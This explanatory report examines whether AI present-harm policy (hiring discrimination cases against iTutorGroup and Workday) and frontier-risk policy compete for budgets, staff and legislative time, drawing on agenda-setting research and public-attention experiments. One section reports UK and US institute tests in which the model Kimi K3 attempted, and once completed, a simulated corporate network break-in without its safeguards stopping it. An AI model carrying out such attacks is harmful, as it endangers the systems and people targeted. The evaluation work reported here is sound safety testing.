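# Do present-harm and frontier-risk AI policies compete for regulators' staff, budgets and legislative time?

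## What are the two AI policy agendas, and which public resources do they need?

Public policy on artificial intelligence (AI) has two broad agendas. The present-harm agenda covers harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, privacy loss and unsafe consumer products. The frontier-risk agenda covers severe dangers from the most capable AI models, such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control, where people could no longer correct or stop an AI system. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union pursue both. Some critics say that the frontier-risk agenda takes money, staff and lawmakers' time from the present-harm agenda. Others say that the two grow together, or that their resources come from different sources. Judging these claims requires knowing what work each agenda involves, who does it and who pays for it.

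### A hiring tool that rejected older applicants

iTutorGroup, a group of three companies, hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces US laws against job discrimination, sued the group. According to the EEOC (2023), iTutorGroup had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and had turned away more than 200 qualified people in this way. HR Dive, a trade news site, reported how one applicant fared. She gave her real birth date and received an immediate rejection. About a day later she sent in the same details with a more recent birth date, and received an offer of an interview.

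The EEOC sued after failing to settle the matter out of court. iTutorGroup denied the allegations but agreed to pay $365,000 to the rejected applicants. It also accepted injunctions against asking for birth dates or discriminating by age or sex, and at least five years of monitoring by the agency. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) described this as the agency's first settlement of a lawsuit over AI discrimination in hiring. A cut-off by birth date is AI only in a loose sense, but the EEOC did not need to show that the software was sophisticated. It relied on the Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967, which, according to the EEOC, protects people aged 40 or older, including job applicants.

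An explicit age limit is an example of disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination. Screening software can also shut out older people without one, for instance by favouring traits that are more common among the young. This is called disparate impact, which is unlawful discrimination, intended or not, by a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

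*What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) gives the example of an employer who requires stockroom workers to be at least six feet tall. Applicants who challenge the rule must first show that it causes a substantial difference between groups, here women and men. EEOC regulations generally set the threshold at 80 per cent of the selection rate for the most selected group, so if the employer hires half of the men who apply, the rate for women would have to be below 40 per cent. The employer must then justify the rule, perhaps by showing that workers need to reach the top shelves. Even then the applicants can win if they prove that a less discriminatory policy, such as providing step stools, would serve the same need. In age cases, the employer can defend the rule more easily, by pointing to a reasonable factor other than age.

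A lawsuit against Workday, which sells recruitment software, is testing how this applies to AI. The first named plaintiff says employers using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 positions. In March 2026, a federal judge held that job applicants may bring disparate-impact claims under the age law, HR Dive (2026) reported. Workday denies the allegations and says it does not train its tools to use or identify age, race or disability. The court has set a class-action hearing for March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

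The two lawsuits differ in the public resources they require. The iTutorGroup applicant could expose the alleged rule by submitting two applications, while a disparate-impact claim requires data on many applicants and people who can analyse it. In the Workday case, private plaintiffs have to provide both. The EEOC can investigate such claims itself, but Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency told its field offices in September 2025 to close their disparate-impact investigations.

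In the UK, a rejected applicant would normally go to an employment tribunal under the Equality Act 2010, which bars "indirect discrimination", the British counterpart of disparate impact. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate the employer, and the data protection regulator can act if the tool misused personal data. EU law also forbids age discrimination at work, but national courts and equality bodies handle the cases. The EU's AI Act strictly regulates hiring software as a "high-risk" AI system, a category that also includes uses in credit and policing. Each country's market surveillance authorities, which check products against EU law, are to enforce the high-risk rules, but a 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Most of the cost of handling a biased hiring tool in the EU therefore falls on national budgets.

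### A model that attacks a simulated company

In July 2026 two government institutes tested how well Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could carry out cyberattacks. One was the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The other was the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and NIST's recent pages use a newer name, abbreviated CAISSI. Both are AI safety institutes in the general sense of government bodies that test advanced AI models, usually without the power to issue fines or bans.

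UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two exercises. In the first, Kimi K3 had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into working attacks. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, whereas the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

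The second exercise was a break-in at a simulated company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best US models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone gave it network access and told it to attack. They also noted that the simulated company had no active defenders and that its designers had built in a way to complete the attack.

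Moonshot planned to release the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, by July 27. The institutes published their findings on July 23. Their assessment does not order a delay or find that anyone broke a law. CAISI could not have compelled anything, because its mission, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, consists of voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations and voluntary standards. UK AISI also depends on cooperation to examine a model before its release. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* reports that the institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, and could compare it with earlier systems because it had run the same tests since 2023.

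The EEOC and the institutes do different kinds of work. Testing bodies such as the institutes measure what a model can do and report the result, which requires computing power and people who know how to attack a network. An enforcement body such as the EEOC investigates whether someone has broken the law and can seek a penalty or remedy, either directly or through a court. It needs investigators, lawyers and technical staff who can analyze a hiring tool.

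For the most capable models, the EU has given both functions to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products. The AI Act sets extra duties for those with systemic risk. If Kimi K3 came onto the EU market, the office would supervise its developer. According to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), the office can request evaluations of a model, issue warnings and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

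This difference in design complicates comparisons between countries. In the US and the UK, the best-known frontier-risk institutions are testing bodies, while the main present-harm institutions are enforcement bodies. A comparison of UK AISI's budget with a regulator's therefore reflects differences in the kind of work as well as in the agenda.

### Where the labels simplify

Some work serves both agendas. An institute that simulates cyberattacks is studying a frontier risk that becomes a present harm once a criminal has used a model to steal from a company. NIST has published guidance on the statistics of language-model evaluations, which an auditor could apply equally well to a chatbot that screens job applicants and one that writes attack code. CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of AI that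 federal agencies buy. The EU's AI Office coordinates enforcement of the whole AI Act, including the rules on high-risk systems.

The labels "present-harm" and "frontier-risk" describe the purpose of a piece of work better than they describe a whole organisation, because institutions also do work that belongs to neither agenda. CAISI's mission includes assessing international competition in AI and guarding against what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so not all of its funding is for frontier-risk work. The EEOC spends much of its effort on complaints that have nothing to do with AI.

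### Money, staff and legislative time

Both agendas need three public resources, which different authorities allot over different periods.

| Resource | United States (federal) | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Congress, usually for one fiscal year at a time | The Treasury sets departments' limits for several years; Parliament approves spending each year | Member states and the European Parliament agree seven-year ceilings and a yearly budget; national governments fund national authorities |
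| Staff | Agencies, within their funding and the White House's yearly budget review | Departments and regulators, within their budgets | The yearly budget limits the Commission's permanent and temporary posts, and the Commission divides them; national governments staff national authorities |
| Legislative time | Party leaders and committee chairs, within a two-year Congress | Mainly the government, within a session that usually lasts a year or somewhat longer | The Commission proposes laws; the Parliament, elected for five years, and the Council of national ministers set their own timetables |

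Reports about US public spending often confuse authorizations with appropriations, which Saturno (2023) distinguishes in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*. An authorization sets out what an agency may do. It can create a programme and suggest a sum for it, but it provides no money. An appropriation is a law that lets the agency commit and spend money, usually within a set period. Congress can therefore authorize an AI testing programme, name a large sum for it and then appropriate nothing. It can also fund work whose authorization has expired, because House and Senate rules, not the Constitution, require authorization to come first. The appropriation shows what an agency had to spend.

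Congress appropriates money yearly, but often late. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* describes the two usual remedies: a continuing resolution, which provides temporary funding when the regular law is late, and a supplemental appropriation, which adds money during the year. Congress also tends to grant lump sums for broad purposes. If one sum covers two programmes, the agency's managers may be able to move money between them, but moving money between separate appropriations usually requires a decision by Congress. Some UK regulators raise part or all of their income from fees on the organisations they oversee, so their budgets depend less on the Treasury's decisions.

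Governments usually count staff in full-time equivalents. One full-time equivalent is one person working full time for a year, so two half-time employees count as one, and a full-time employee who starts halfway through the year counts as a half. The US rules are in *Estimating Employment Levels and the Employment Summary (Schedule Q)* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. An agency adds up its employees' regular hours, including paid leave but not overtime, and divides them by the working hours in the fiscal year (2,088 for 2026). The figure covers only government employees, so an agency that hires contractors to test models or analyse hiring data has more people working for it than its count shows.

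US agencies estimate their staffing for the current and following years during the annual budget review. They have some freedom to decide how many people they need and where to assign them, within the limits of their funding. They can also transfer positions to another agency that does work for them, after giving OMB fifteen days' notice. The White House also influences staffing estimates through OMB, whose 2025 rules tell agencies to plan around the administration's efforts to "streamline, eliminate or reduce programs", whether or not those agencies work on AI.

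Legislative time is harder to count. It includes floor debate, committee hearings and the attention of the few members and aides who negotiate a bill. In the US, a bill that has not become law when a two-year Congress ends must start again in the next one. Appropriations bills take up some of the same time because, according to the Congressional Research Service, they have no special privilege in the Senate and mostly follow the same rules as other legislation. Many US state legislatures have even less time because they meet for only a few months of the year.

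Neither of the two cases above depended on a new AI law. The EEOC used a statute from 1967, and the British and American governments set up their institutes in 2023 without passing legislation. Supporters of either agenda need legislators' time when they seek new powers or duties. Those concerned with frontier risk usually seek a frontier-model bill, which puts safety duties on developers of the most capable AI models. The present-harm counterpart is an automated-decision bill, which regulates the use of AI in decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, often to prevent discrimination.

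## What would show that one agenda takes resources from the other?

Displacement means that one agenda loses resources it would have kept if the other had not gained any. Timing alone does not prove it. A government might open an AI safety institute and cut its discrimination regulator's resources in the same year, but have planned the cut long before or paid for the institute from another source. Proof of displacement requires identifying how resources could have moved from one agenda to the other and finding evidence that they did.

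### Four routes

One agenda takes resources from the other most directly when both are funded under the same spending ceiling. If a finance ministry gives a department a fixed sum, and the department pays for both a testing institute and an enforcement body, more money for one leaves less for the department's other work. By contrast, a UK regulator funded by fees does not lose income when the Treasury gives more to UK AISI.

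One agenda can take staff from the other even when their budgets are separate, if both recruit from the same pool. Suppose a country has 50 people who can analyse a machine-learning system and will work for a government salary. If a testing institute hires 30, a regulator with money for 25 auditors can hire only 20. The evidence of displacement would be vacancies and slower investigations at the regulator, not a smaller budget. The shortage would ease if universities or private companies supplied more specialists.

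Bills can also compete for a shared legislative calendar, since a committee may have time to finish only one AI bill before the session ends. The political scientists Jones and Baumgartner point out in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that hearings in Congress can reduce the time for floor debate and votes. However, according to *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (2024), published in *Policy & Politics*, policymakers schedule certain issues to come up again periodically so that they are sure to receive attention at some point. A law with an expiry date may therefore get time on the calendar that a proposal for a new automated-decision law would have to compete for.

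The last route is limited attention among decision-makers. In Jones and Baumgartner's account, a person either attends to a subject or does not. Governments partly escape this limit by giving subjects to specialised units that work in parallel, but major policy changes still need the attention of the main policymaking institutions. A minister who spends the spring on frontier risk may never ask for more money for the discrimination regulator or sponsor its bill. Lost attention can therefore lead to later losses of money, staff and legislative time.

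### What the evidence would have to establish

A convincing case of displacement meets four tests:

1. The two agendas draw on the same pool of money, people or time.
2. One agenda's gain coincides with the other's loss.
3. The records show a choice between them.
4. No third cause explains the loss.

A regulator can lose resources even if its current staff is not cut. If a department plans to give its regulator ten more auditors and then assigns those posts to a testing institute, the regulator has lost ten posts. Posts that an advocate hoped for but the department never planned to provide do not count as a loss.

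Gains and losses may also fall in different years. Jones and Baumgartner compared yearly changes in US budgets, laws and congressional hearings, and found that governments tend to enter new areas in a rush but withdraw from old ones more cautiously. They suggest that groups with a stake in a programme can slow its decline more easily than they can prevent another's expansion. A new institute could therefore reach its full size in a year, while the regulator that loses resources to it shrinks over several, as people leave and nobody replaces them. It makes sense to allow for such delays, but comparing changes over a longer period also makes it more likely that unrelated gains and losses will look connected.

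Evidence of a choice between the two agendas might be a budget request that pays for one programme by cutting another, a notice transferring staff, or a committee chair's statement that one bill must wait for the other. Such records are scarce for attention, because a meeting that isn't held leaves no minutes. The choice may not even have been deliberate. Jones and Baumgartner describe a crowding effect that leads a government to rank problems unintentionally. A warning that would lead to action in a quiet year may not do so in a busy one. The absence of a record is therefore good evidence that money wasn't transferred, but weak evidence that attention wasn't lost.

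A change of government, a court ruling, a hiring freeze or a general effort to reduce a deficit could also explain why one agenda loses resources as the other gains them. One way to check is to look at similar bodies outside AI. If a government cuts the budgets of its food, housing and workplace inspectors by a tenth and does the same to its AI auditors, spending on frontier risk is unlikely to be the cause. If it cuts only the AI auditors' budget, frontier-risk spending becomes a more likely cause, though a minister who dislikes discrimination rules might have made the cut anyway.

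### An invented department with 100 to spend

A hypothetical department has a budget ceiling of 100 units. It spends 40 on the present-harm agenda, 30 on the frontier-risk agenda and 30 on rural broadband. The table gives three possible budgets for the following year.

| | Present-harm agenda | Frontier-risk agenda | Broadband | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Next year: transfer between the agendas | 35 | 35 | 30 | 100 |
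| Next year: both lose to broadband | 25 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Next year: the ceiling rises | 45 | 45 | 30 | 120 |

Comparing only the two AI budgets can't show whether one agenda took money from the other. Suppose the present-harm agenda has a third more money than the frontier-risk agenda this year, and the two have equal budgets next year. Money could have moved from the present-harm agenda to the frontier-risk agenda, both could have lost money to broadband, or both could have grown. A headline saying that the government now spends as much on hypothetical dangers as on real ones would be accurate in all three cases.

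Tracking each budget over time, along with the rest of the department's spending, distinguishes these cases but does not show what caused the changes. The figures in the transfer row could have come about another way. Suppose a new minister opposes the discrimination programme, cuts it by 5 and gives the money to broadband. Meanwhile, a broadband contract worth 5 falls through, and officials use that money to test AI models. The result is again 35, 35 and 30, but the cut would have happened even if the frontier-risk agenda had gained nothing. A researcher would need the department's records to tell the two explanations apart.

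One agenda can also take resources from the other when both budgets grow. Suppose the department expected its ceiling to rise to 120, and its draft budget gave 55 to the present-harm agenda and 35 to the frontier-risk agenda. If ministers then moved 10 from the first to the second, leaving each with 45, the present-harm agenda would have lost 10 even though its budget rose from 40. Without such a draft, an analyst might compare the budget with normal growth instead. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) puts the growth of the typical US programme since 1947 at about 4 per cent a year. At that rate the present-harm budget would have reached only 41.6, so 45 looks generous. The draft is the better guide because it records what this department intended.

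Percentages can also mislead. When the ceiling rises to 120, the present-harm agenda's share of the budget falls from 40 to 37.5 per cent, although it has more money than before. Shares always add up to 100 per cent, so when one programme's share grows, another's must shrink, even if no programme has lost money.

### Is the agenda a fixed size?

The claim that AI's two agendas must compete rests on an older idea about public problems. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) treated public attention as a scarce resource that problems compete for in "public arenas" such as the news media. Each arena has a finite "carrying capacity", a term from ecology for the largest population that a habitat can support. A problem also needs continuing drama to keep its place. But in their model, links between arenas can also help problems grow. For example, a newspaper investigation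 may lead to a hearing, which then produces more news.

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, developed this into a stricter theory, in which agenda-setting is a zero-sum game where one issue rises at the expense of others. An American network newscast of about 22 minutes has room for 12 to 15 stories. The public can also hold only a few concerns at once. Even when researchers let people name as many important issues as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average. Zhu applied the same reasoning to government. Individual policymakers have limited attention, and together they have limited resources to allocate, so Zhu regarded budgets as the best measure of the policy agenda.

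Zhu's own test, however, used news and opinion polls on three issues in the United States between June 1990 and April 1991: the federal budget deficit, the conflict in the Persian Gulf and the recession. For each pair, Zhu estimated whether news about one issue attracted people who had been worried about the other. War news drew concern away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as the allied forces built up, while deficit news drew concern away from the war around the government shutdown in October 1990. But news about the deficit or the war increased concern about the recession, perhaps because reporters often speculated about the damage to the economy.

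Zhu concluded that competition was the norm because four of the six relationships fitted the theory, but only two of those four were statistically significant, and both were between the deficit and the war. Zhu also had only 16 polls for a period of 48 weeks and filled the gaps by interpolation. The model assumed that people moved only among these three issues, which made up 40 per cent of their answers on average.

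Thirty years later, Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, used a much longer record of Gallup polls, from 1958 to 2020, that asked Americans about the country's most important problem. They found that the public agenda was essentially competitive and that the balance between competition and cooperation had not changed over time. This is the best evidence for a tight limit on public attention, although asking about the "most important" problem encourages people to leave others out. Issues involving materialistic values, which broadly concern economic and physical security, were more likely to compete, while those involving postmaterialistic values, such as self-expression and quality of life, were more likely to rise together. AI policy includes both kinds of issue, because fraud and cyberattacks threaten people's security, while privacy and equal treatment are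 closer to the postmaterialist group.

Evidence from government itself gives less support to the idea that the agenda has a fixed size. Jones and Baumgartner counted congressional hearings from 1946 to 1999 and found that the yearly total varied a great deal. It levelled off at around 1,700 in the mid-1970s and fell sharply after the Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994. As the number of hearings grew, Congress took up newer concerns such as social services and the environment without dropping foreign affairs and the economy. Jones, Theriault and Whyman, in *The Great Broadening* (2019), trace a similar expansion from the late 1950s through the 1970s, when the federal government moved into areas it had previously left to civil society or to state and local governments.

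The hearings on business show how easily growth or decline in a whole agenda can look like a contest between its parts. Jones and Baumgartner separated hearings about regulating business from those about promoting it, for example by helping small firms. Promotion's share of the time fell from around 60 per cent between the late 1940s and the mid-1950s to under 20 per cent in 1969, while regulation's share grew. Much of the later regulatory work was an addition, though, because the number of business hearings tripled between the late 1940s and the early 1990s. Promotion regained a larger share in the 1990s, mainly because Congress had lost interest in regulating business. The whole subject was shrinking by then, as both AI agendas do in the invented department when their money goes to broadband.

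Jones and Baumgartner do not conclude that agendas can grow without limit. Problems can develop faster than a government can add the capacity to deal with them, so at any moment some have to wait. Whether two agendas compete therefore depends partly on the period being compared. In the last month of a legislative session, time spent on one AI bill may well be taken from another. Over ten years, a legislature can create a new subcommittee, hire more aides and take up both subjects, if its members want to.

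The theory also makes third causes harder to identify, because an issue's natural decline may itself result from competition. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) argue in *AIDS in the 1980s* that issues pass through stages, and that competition for attention moves them from one stage to the next. Even if they are right, the competitor could be any other issue. Attention to AI discrimination might decline because of a war or a recession, with frontier risk playing no part.

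### When one risk draws attention to others

Attention to one danger of a technology can also increase attention to its other dangers. Jones and Baumgartner give the example of nuclear power. In the 1950s Americans saw it mainly as a form of progress, but by the 1960s they associated it with environmental damage, unsafe workplaces and the spread of nuclear weapons. Concern about all three problems grew as the favourable image faded, even though such different problems might have competed for attention. This happened partly because of events and partly because opponents pressed their arguments. Similarly, a frightening test result from an AI model could make legislators doubt that developers can police themselves, which would also help supporters of an automated-decision bill.

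The closest parallel to the dispute over AI comes from the environmental movement. Critics complained that climate change had displaced older causes such as biodiversity; the British politician Zac Goldsmith said that "a lot of stuff slipped off the agenda". Boscarino (2015), in *Paving the way or crowding out?*, tested this claim on eight large US environmental groups, including the Sierra Club and Greenpeace USA. She used archived copies of their websites from 1998 to 2013 to count the issues each group listed every year and to identify when climate change became a priority. Based on work by Hilgartner and Bosk and by Zhu, she expected the lists to shrink, but they generally grew after a group made climate change a priority.

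That is evidence against automatic displacement, but a list of issues doesn't show how much effort a group puts into each one. A group can add three campaigns to its website while moving staff and money out of the older ones. Boscarino also examined financial statements, which showed that climate change took a significant percentage of funding, but only three of the eight groups broke down their spending by issue. Growth on both sides also doesn't prove that one cause helped the other. Claims of mutual support, like claims of displacement, need to be checked for third causes. A wealthy donor or a new president might have encouraged all kinds of environmental work, and the release of a popular chatbot might increase interest in both AI agendas at once.

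The environmental case also suggests how an older concern could lose attention while attention to the wider subject grows. In *Ascendant Public Opinion*, Egan, Konisky and Mullin (2022) describe how people come to see a new concern as an example of a broader issue, and how it then dominates their thinking about that issue. Over three decades, US news coverage of the environment focused increasingly on climate change, which also played a growing part in Americans' views of the environment as a whole. If frontier risk came to dominate AI policy in this way, a rise in attention to "AI risk" could hide a fall in attention to discrimination, so studies have to measure attention to frontier risk and to discrimination separately.

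## Who says the agendas compete, and what do studies of public attention show?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 AI professors signed it, as did AI company executives. In the following months, critics complained that such warnings drew attention away from the harms AI was already causing. They usually spoke of "existential risk", a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The frontier-risk agenda covers more than existential risk, so an argument against extinction warnings doesn't necessarily apply to work such as the tests of Kimi K3.

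### What the critics said in 2023

Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In October 2023 she said that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Her version of the complaint is the easiest to test, because there are records of budgets and legislative calendars.

Most critics spoke more loosely about attention. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said in June 2023 that a "sci-fi narrative" distracted from "tractable areas that we could start working on today". Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the Signal messaging app, said a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was drawing attention away from the problem regulation needed to solve. *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (Meyer, 2023) reported on a speech she gave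 in Berlin that month and listed the harms she had in mind, including bias, disinformation and the scanning of phones to get around encrypted messaging.

The journal *Nature* took the same side in an editorial that June. Its editors wrote that talk of AI destroying humanity "hinders effective regulation of the societal harms AI is causing right now". They also suspected a commercial motive, arguing that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. The philosopher Huw Price criticised that argument in *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

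Yet some people in the industry made the same complaint. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned in November 2023 that speculative predictions could crowd out "proximate challenges". The investor Marc Andreessen also dismissed fears of extinction as unscientific, Meyer noted, but wanted companies to build AI as fast as they could. People who want governments to spend less time on frontier risk may therefore not want that time to go to discrimination.

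Few critics explained how one agenda would take resources from the other. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the fullest attempt in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in *Noema* magazine in July 2023. They pointed out that governments pass only a certain number of laws each year and that funders have to choose between problems. Attention is limited too, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so public debate can converge on one subject.

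Richards and colleagues also argued that a legislature worried about a rogue superintelligence might restrict the open release of AI models and training data, which could make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies. The agendas would then conflict over the content of laws, but one wouldn't displace the other, because a new law could make a regulator's job harder without reducing its money or staff.

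Richards and colleagues' conclusion about priorities depends on extinction being very unlikely. They compared it to an asteroid strike, which societies spend little to prevent because they have more pressing problems. A reader who thinks the danger is substantial could accept their argument about limited resources and still conclude that money should move towards frontier risk. They also expected some of the losses to fall outside AI, for example on efforts to address climate change or pandemics. They allowed that talk of rogue AI might help draw policymakers' attention to AI safety, though they feared it could backfire. They gave reasons to expect competition but cited no case of a budget cut or an abandoned bill.

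### The complaint since 2025

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, has a more qualified position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to the "outsized attention" given to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, while existing models already need governing.

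Much of Müller and Spielkamp's criticism concerns longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. If a planner multiplies even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by a nearly unlimited number of future people, no present harm can outweigh the result. Müller and Spielkamp accept that research on long-term safety and work on present accountability could in theory inform each other, but they think this stops being possible once one side's method guarantees that its concerns come first. Some donors may choose projects this way, but a finance ministry can pay for tests of AI-assisted cyberattacks without accepting longtermist reasoning.

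Müller and Spielkamp cite a 2023 overview which found that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. The foundation's fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's forums on AI policy. The sum shows that frontier-risk research had a wealthy backer, but not that the backer would otherwise have paid for work on discrimination. The fellowship is better evidence of influence over legislators' attention, though Müller and Spielkamp don't identify a bill or hearing that lost its place as a result.

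Critics have targeted the promise of AGI as well as the fear of it. The AI Now Institute, a research group that Whittaker co-founded, has argued that this promise is "tilting the scales" in debates about how AI affects society. *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), a fromjason.xyz essay attacking a video interview about AI and extinction, quoted Whittaker's line about the ghost story again two and a half years later.

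The complaint resurfaced in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The following week, Ball (2026) restated the case against such warnings in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. So did Richard Seymour in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), which, like the *Nature* editorial, treats predictions of extinction as good for business.

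### Replies from people worried about frontier risk

Brauner and Chan (2023), two volunteers who had helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures, answered the critics that August. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, they called the choice between present harms and extinction a "false dichotomy" because both have some of the same causes.

One cause is that developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. Brauner and Chan cite an American health system that used an algorithm to allocate care by need. The algorithm used past spending to measure need, and because less had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. The same inability to specify what a system should do could be far more dangerous in a more capable model. The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability, which encourages organisations to use AI before checking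 that it is safe.

Brauner and Chan reasoned from this common cause to policies that could serve both agendas, including independent audits, public oversight of computing power and more public funding for research outside companies. Auditors had already exposed bias in facial recognition and might also catch a model that tried to escape human control. But the two kinds of risk may still need different staff, and Brauner and Chan acknowledged that the work on them sometimes differs.

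Price replied to *Nature* that in risk management, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price suggested commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, roughly one per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the human species. By that standard, critics would have to show that extinction was extraordinarily improbable to justify setting the subject aside.

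This argument is about what frontier risk deserves, so it can't show that the present-harm agenda has lost nothing. It might even justify taking some of that agenda's resources. Price conceded that "with finite time and money available, choices need to be made", but thought this favoured dealing with short-term and long-term risks together, to avoid inefficient specialisation.

The reverse complaint, that work on present harms crowds out frontier risk, is much harder to find. Price objected to critics who wanted to push extinction aside, but blamed their reasoning, not spending on discrimination. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse* (March 2026) comes closer, lamenting that public interest in extinction had faded. It attributes this to familiarity, as people had started using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday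 parties. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, complained of public ignorance, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public".

Donor funding may help explain this imbalance. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the previous decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Campaigners with their own donors have less reason to resent the budget of a regulator that handles discrimination.

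### Do extinction headlines make people care less about present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of the claim at the level of individuals. It reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited them through Prolific, a company that supplies paid survey participants, and balanced the samples by ideology and gender. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

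Three groups of participants read five headlines with short introductions, with each group reading about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A fourth group read none. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. All participants then rated statements about all three topics. In the first study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up probability with severity, so in the second study participants separately rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third study used all three measures.

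The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings. The last column gives the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines had made no difference, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually call a result significant if this probability is below 0.05.

| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
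| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven effects of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate risks is negative, though distraction should make them negative. The only significant effect, in the first study, is positive. People who read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing harms such as bias and misinformation. In the third study, participants overall rated immediate risks well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and about the same for impact.

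In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study found no such fall. Its reported figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval, or range of plausible effects, from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the earlier one. However, the third study had no British participants, so people in the UK may respond differently. Hoes and Gilardi describe the overall evidence as mixed and say they found no consistent sign of distraction, which is more cautious than their title.

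The design also makes distraction harder to detect. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could give high ratings to both bias and extinction. The Gallup question behind Peng and Zhu's evidence of competition instead makes people choose. Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rank outcomes in the first two studies, but based their main test on the separate ratings. Their participants also saw only five headlines in a single survey. Months of heavy coverage might have a different effect, especially if newspapers ran fewer stories about discrimination to make room for it.

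### Searches and grants in 2023

A 2023 analysis looked outside the laboratory for signs that AI extinction risk had distracted from present harms in the months after it became a major news story. The analyst worked in AI governance and was closer to the frontier-risk side. The evidence consisted of new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of advocates concerned with present harms, grants to their organisations, and a comparison with environmentalism. Boscarino's study of campaign groups is more informative on that comparison.

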